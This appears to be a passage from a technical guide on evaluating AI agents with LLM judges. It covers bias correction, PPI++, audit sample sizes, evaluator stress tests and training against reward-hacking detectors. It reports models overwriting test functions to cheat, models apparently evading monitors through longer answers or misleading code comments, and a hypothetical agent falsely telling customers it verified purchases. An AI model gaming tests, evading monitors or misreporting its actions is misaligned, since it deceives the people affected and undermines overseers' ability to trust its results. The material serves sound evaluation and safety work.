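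$$J = tq + f(1-q),$$

and solving for $q$ gives the correction:

$$q = \frac{J - f}{t - f} = \frac{\text{judged rate} - \text{false acceptance rate}}{\text{true acceptance rate} - \text{false acceptance rate}}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval. In the paper's example, a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Its raw score is too high for models with a true accuracy below 75% and too low for models above that. The raw score also shrinks differences between models, so a real gain of 10 points appears as a gain of 6.

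The invented agent from the section on optimisation shows how the correction can fail. Before optimisation, the judge accepted 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Afterwards the judged rate was 59.25%. A team that still used the old error rates would calculate

$$\frac{0.5925 - 0.05}{0.95 - 0.05} \approx 0.603$$

The agent was actually right 45% of the time, so the "corrected" score of 60.3% is even further from the truth than the raw one. The judge had begun to accept 30% of the agent's wrong answers, and with that rate the formula gives the right result:

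$$\frac{0.5925 - 0.30}{0.95 - 0.30} = 0.45$$

We can't tell from the judge's scores alone which calculation is correct. A judged rate of 59.25% is equally consistent with a better agent, if the judge's error rates stayed the same, and a worse agent, if they changed to the new ones. Someone has to label outputs from the new policy to find out, and do so again after every later policy change.

Lee and colleagues show that the formula still holds when the mix of right and wrong answers changes, as long as the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is right. Reward hacking breaks this condition because the policy learns to write the wrong answers that the judge tends to accept.

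### Error rates borrowed from another model

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested what happens when a team measures a judge's errors once and reuses that measurement. It compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. The table shows what a team would have concluded from each of two judges.

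| Estimate of Gemma's lead in biology | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, with each model's own labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong conclusion much worse, and its confidence intervals excluded zero, so the team would have been confident in the wrong conclusion. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but gave intervals about 100 points wide or more. Only PPI++, a method explained below, got the direction right, but it exaggerated the lead.

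The judges were much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Youden's index, a standard measure of this ability, is $t - f$, which is also the denominator of the correction. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. Mistral Large scored 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing by 0.09 magnifies any error in the measured rates about elevenfold.

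Fiedler recommends reporting this index for each model, along with the difference between models. A large difference is a good reason not to share error rates across models, but sharing can still mislead when the difference is small. In mathematics, the differences in the index were small enough to be due to chance and the models were practically tied, yet the shared correction put Gemma 5.7 to 8.9 points behind.

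Fiedler compared two separate models rather than one policy before and after optimisation. The risk is probably at least as great after optimisation, because optimisation favours outputs that the judge mistakenly scores highly.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version of its method that allows separate error rates for different kinds of output within a single evaluation. This could help if, for example, a judge is lenient only towards long answers, but the team still needs current labels to set the rates.

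### Deciding whether to use the judge at all

Once a team has labelled a random sample of the new policy's outputs, it can estimate the policy's quality from the share that are good. Adding the judge's scores is worthwhile only if they make that estimate more precise.

PPI++ combines both sources. It starts with the share of good outputs among the labelled ones, then adjusts for whether the judge scored that sample higher or lower than everything else:

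$$\hat{q} = \text{labelled rate} + \lambda\,(\text{judged rate overall} - \text{judged rate in the sample})$$

Suppose people label 200 answers and find 84 right, or 42%. The judge accepted 55% of those 200 but 59.25% of all answers, so the sample was probably a little worse than average. The weight $\lambda$ depends on how well the judge's verdicts track the labels. Here it would be about 0.67, which raises the estimate from 42% to 44.8%.

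The next table gives approximate 95% margins of error for the invented agent, calculated from the standard variance formulas. It assumes 200 labels from the policy under evaluation and a very large number of judged answers.

| Method | Before optimisation (true rate 50%) | After optimisation (true rate 45%) |
|---|---|---|
| Count the labels only | ±6.9 points | ±6.9 points |
| Correction formula | ±3.4 points | ±7.9 points |
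| PPI++ | ±3.0 points | ±5.2 points |

Before optimisation, the judge roughly halves the uncertainty. After optimisation, the correction formula does worse than ignoring the judge, though PPI++ still benefits somewhat from using it. This agrees with Fiedler's report that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ more efficient than the correction formula.

None of these methods can fix bad labels. If a model supplied most of the labels, as it did for Wahi's code-quality set, the corrected score mostly estimates agreement with that model. The methods also assume that the labelled outputs are a representative sample. If people label only answers that the judge accepted, both $t$ and $f$ equal 100% and the formula divides by zero.

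### How many runs to read

Some faults matter even if they are too rare to move an average. If a fault occurs in a fraction $p$ of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ random runs is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Reviewers also miss faults. If they miss 30% of them, a fault in 2% of runs is as hard to find as one in 1.4% of runs would be for a perfect reviewer.

| Runs read | Fault in 2% of runs | Fault in 1% of runs | Fault in 2% of runs, reviewers miss 30% |
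|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 39% | 51% |
| 100 | 87% | 63% | 76% |
| 149 | 95% | 78% | 88% |
| 213 | 99% | 88% | 95% |
| 299 | over 99% | 95% | 99% |

To have a 95% chance of catching a fault at least once, a team therefore needs to review 149 runs if the fault affects 2% of runs, 299 if it affects 1%, and 213 if it affects 2% but reviewers sometimes miss it. A spot-check of 50 runs finds common problems, but with imperfect reviewers it has only slightly better than an even chance of catching a 2% fault.

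An audit of 149 runs would probably find a fault that occurs in at least 2% of runs, but it could miss a rarer one, so a clean result does not show that the agent is free of faults. The runs also have to be spread across customers, tasks and dates, because 149 runs from one customer on one afternoon may repeat the same easy request.

Measuring a change takes far more labels than finding an example. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 45%, a team needs about 1,560 labelled answers from each version. Running both versions on the same tasks usually reduces this number, because difficult tasks then affect both equally.

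### Random samples and suspicious ones

Auditors find more faults per hour when they read suspicious runs first. In the earlier example with Belenky and colleagues' probe, 2% of all runs were hacks, but about a quarter of the flagged ones were. On average, 50 flagged runs would contain about 13 hacks, while 50 random runs would contain one.

But the flagged runs can't supply the overall rate. Out of 10,000 runs, the probe would flag 656, including 166 hacks, and miss 34 hacks among the other 9,344. Those may be the new kinds that nobody has taught it to recognise. The team can combine the two groups by weighting each by its size:

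$$0.0656 \times 0.253 + 0.9344 \times 0.0036 \approx 0.02$$

Reviewers have to estimate the second rate from a random sample of unflagged runs. They would need to read about 820 of them for a 95% chance of seeing even one hack.

Answers with unusually high scores are also worth auditing, since optimisation concentrates whatever the judge overrates among them. In the invented agent's case, 28% of the accepted answers are wrong. But a team that reads only high-scoring answers will never see the good work its judge rejects.

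It is sensible for auditors to spend part of their reading time on suspicious runs and reserve a fixed part for random ones. Only the random sample can show how often the targeted search misses problems, but it is tempting to cut when time is short because most of it is dull.

### The Evaluator Stress Test

A team can also select suspicious outputs by testing what their scores depend on. In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) change the exploitable features of an answer, keep its content, and have the judge score it again. A good answer should keep most of its score when its bullet points are rewritten as paragraphs.

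For each answer, the test produces five versions with a different format and about the same length. It produces another five with altered content and the same format. If $\Delta_{\text{fmt}}$ is the average loss of score from changing the format and $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ the average loss from changing the content, the test statistic is

$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}}{\Delta_{\text{fmt}} + \Delta_{\text{cnt}} + \epsilon},$$

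where $\epsilon$ again prevents division by zero. Suppose an answer scores 8.2 out of 10, falls to 6.2 when reformatted, and falls to 7.7 when its content changes. The losses are 2.0 and 0.5, so $G$ is about 0.8. That is above the threshold of 0.6, and the test flags the answer.

Su's reformatting experiment used a similar idea but added structure to answers to see whether their scores rose. Unlike Su's experiment, the stress test has other models check that each new version still means the same as the original. On a sample, people agreed that the meaning was the same in 87% of cases. When a format change failed the check, the false alarm rate rose from 6.2% to 18.3%.

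The content half of the test is less convincing. It changes the content by paraphrasing the answer or extracting its main points, but a faithful paraphrase shouldn't change the answer's quality. A good judge would then barely lower its score for either a format or a content change, and $G$ would depend on small chance differences in the scores. The paper also says that $G$ lies between 0 and 1, but the losses in its own example of a gamed answer (0.31 for format and −0.12 for content) give a value above 1.

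To validate the method, Akter and colleagues trained Llama-3 models on four kinds of task, using GPT-4 or Llama-3-70B as the judge, and had three people label each of 1,200 pairs of responses. The headline figures are 74.2% precision (the share of flags that were correct) and 78.6% recall (the share of gamed outputs that were flagged). Those figures match only one of the 32 test conditions, and other tables in the paper give an overall precision of 71.7% and recall of 75.2%.

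Both sets of figures describe three detectors working together. The second detector compares the judge's scores with human scores over time and raises an alarm when their correlation falls. The third looks for right answers reached by invalid reasoning. The table shows the share of gamed outputs caught by the stress test, by the correlation tracker, and by all three detectors together.

| Kind of gaming | Stress test | Correlation tracker | All detectors |
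|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on format | 76.4% | 48.2% | 79.1% |
| Confident false claims | 14.2% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Agreeing with the user | 11.7% | 67.1% | 70.8% |
| Invented citations | 18.3% | 71.4% | 74.6% |

An invented citation is just as false in a paragraph as in a list, so changing the format barely affects the score. The stress test therefore helps find one family of hacks, but passing it is little evidence that the others are absent.

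The paper also reports 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall for games and simulated robots. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) had already reported the same figures for six detectors that did not include such a test, so these figures aren't evidence for the stress test.

The early-warning result should also be interpreted with caution. Over ten training checkpoints, the correlation between GPT-4's scores and human scores fell from 0.84 to 0.61. The detectors raised an alarm at checkpoint 4 with GPT-4 as the judge and at checkpoint 3 with Llama-3-70B. Across the experiments, they typically raised an alarm three checkpoints before people began to prefer the other model's answers more than half the time.

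Those alarms came from the correlation tracker, which needs human scores to compare with the judge's. The paper says its monitoring needs no more human labels after an initial calibration, but does not explain how the tracker would then detect a new divergence. Its protocol also allows no alarms during the first five checkpoints, which are reserved for calibration, yet both reported alarms fall within them. The result supports regular human labelling during training more than an automatic early warning.

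### When a detector becomes part of the reward

A team with a detector can use its verdicts in training so that hacks no longer raise the reward. One group of researchers tested this with Qwen3-4B on programming problems where the model could overwrite the function that tested its code. Without any intervention, the model learned to do this within about 80 to 100 training steps and ended up cheating on 79% of test problems.

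The researchers compared two remedies for answers that a monitor flagged as hacks. The penalty subtracted the full reward for a correct answer. Screening removed the flagged answers from the training update, so the model learned nothing from them directly. The researchers ran each combination of remedy and monitor three times.

With a perfect monitor, both remedies worked. Cheating stayed near zero with the penalty and at 0.9% with screening, and the models became better at programming than one trained without the loophole. Screening did slightly worse because the model could still earn reward for a correct program that also tried to overwrite the test, and those attempts became more common.

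Less accurate monitors reduced the models' coding ability. Penalties suppressed cheating better than screening but tended to do more damage to programming, because penalizing honest work teaches the model to avoid whatever that work contained, while screening it out only leaves less to learn from. The LLM judge caught most hacks during training but was right only about half the time. Using it to assign penalties still gave some protection, but when it was used for screening, two of the three runs ended in widespread cheating. Both methods reduced what the models learned.

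Even a monitor that is right 90% of the time can leave cheating profitable. In this experiment a correct answer earned 3.0 and correct formatting earned 0.5. A hack that the monitor caught kept only the 0.5, while one that it missed kept 3.5. The average reward for hacking was therefore

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.80,$$

which is more than the 0.5 for an honest wrong answer. On problems the model could not solve, cheating still paid. The penalty would have had to be at least 3.33 instead of 3.0 to remove that advantage, and a larger penalty also costs more each time the monitor wrongly flags honest work.

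Some models may also have learned to get past the monitor. In runs where cheating broke out, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points between the start and end of training. In one run, the answers grew much longer, and the LLM judge was worse at detecting hacks in long answers. In another, the model wrote more misleading comments in its code while a probe was monitoring it. There were too few such runs to show that the monitor caused these changes.

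Training a detector against an adversary may make it harder to evade. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) first trained one model to exploit a reward model and avoid detection while another network learned to catch it. They then froze the detector and used it to reduce the reward for suspicious answers when training a fresh policy. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of programs that gamed their tests fell from 56.9% to 18.4%, and the pass rate on hidden tests rose slightly, from 37.1% to 38.4%. GPT-4 was used to classify programs as gaming, so the gaming rates depend on another judge. Even with the detector, the gaming rate remained well above the 3.8% measured before this training began.

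### Training with a check or keeping it for audit

These experiments are a good reason to use an accurate check in training. If a detector is used only for monitoring, a model may train for weeks and learn a hack that a penalty would have prevented.

A check used in training is no longer independent evidence. If a policy trains against a detector and the detector then finds nothing, the policy may have stopped cheating or started cheating in ways the detector misses. The researchers in the programming experiment could tell which had happened because they had a complete set of tests outside the reward. When Akter and colleagues trained models to evade their stress test, the test's recall fell from 78.6% to 68.7% and its false alarms rose from 5.1% to 12.3%.

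A team with two checks can train with one and audit with the other, but the checks need to fail in different ways. Two prompts for the same judge aren't different enough. A state check in training and blind human review in the audit are a better pair, because the state check examines records, while human reviewers can notice a misleading explanation. The most accurate check isn't always the best one for training, because the team also needs a reliable check for the audit.

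Like a holdout, an audit becomes part of the optimisation loop if a team uses it to choose between versions. Suppose an optimiser produces ten versions that all have a fault in 2% of runs, and the team audits 149 new runs of each, stopping as soon as one version has a clean result. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one of the ten passes is about 40%. The team should therefore record every failed attempt and audit the final candidate again on new runs.

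### A release decision

A hypothetical company uses an agent to decide whether its warranty covers each customer's claim and to write the reply. An automatic optimiser has been revising the agent's prompt for a month, and the team has to choose between the old and new versions.

The judge accepts 78% of the old version's replies to recent claims and 86% of the new version's. On a holdout of 200 older claims, a program compares the agent's decisions with reference answers, and both versions get 162 right. The holdout doesn't measure how well the replies are written, so clearer writing could explain the judge's higher score. With only 200 claims, the holdout could also miss a change of a few percentage points.

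The team therefore draws 300 recent claims at random and runs both versions on them. Without knowing which version wrote each reply, reviewers decide whether the whole reply is acceptable and compare it with the transcript. Reviewing all 600 replies takes 50 hours at five minutes each.

| Result on 300 claims | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable replies | 240 (80%) | 240 (80%) |
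| Acceptable replies the judge accepted | 223 of 240 (93%) | 228 of 240 (95%) |
| Unacceptable replies the judge accepted | 11 of 60 (18%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| Replies that claim a check the agent never made | 1 | 9 |

The new version is no better overall. About four-fifths of its eight-point gain comes from unacceptable replies that the judge now accepts. If the team had corrected the new score with the old version's error rates, it would have estimated that 91% of replies were acceptable and reported an 11-point improvement.

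The last row shows a more serious problem. In nine cases, the new version told a customer it had checked the purchase register, although its transcript contains no such lookup. The old version did this once. If the versions were equally prone to this, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. The new version's true rate is probably between 1.6% and 5.6%. At 4,000 claims a month, even the lower rate means more than 60 customers receive a false statement.

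Now that the reviewers have found the fault, a program can check every run for it by comparing the claims in each letter with the log of register lookups. The team reads the new prompt and finds an added line, "Confirm that the purchase has been verified." This line probably raised the judge's score because verified claims sound more reliable, and the agent could follow it without verifying anything.

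The team should keep the old version in service because the new one makes false statements and has no measured benefit to offset them. The team can then remove the line, let the agent mention a lookup only if one has been recorded, and test the revised version on claims not used in this decision. The program can count false statements about the register in all of those runs, so the reviewers can use their next random sample mainly to find faults that nobody has thought to look for.
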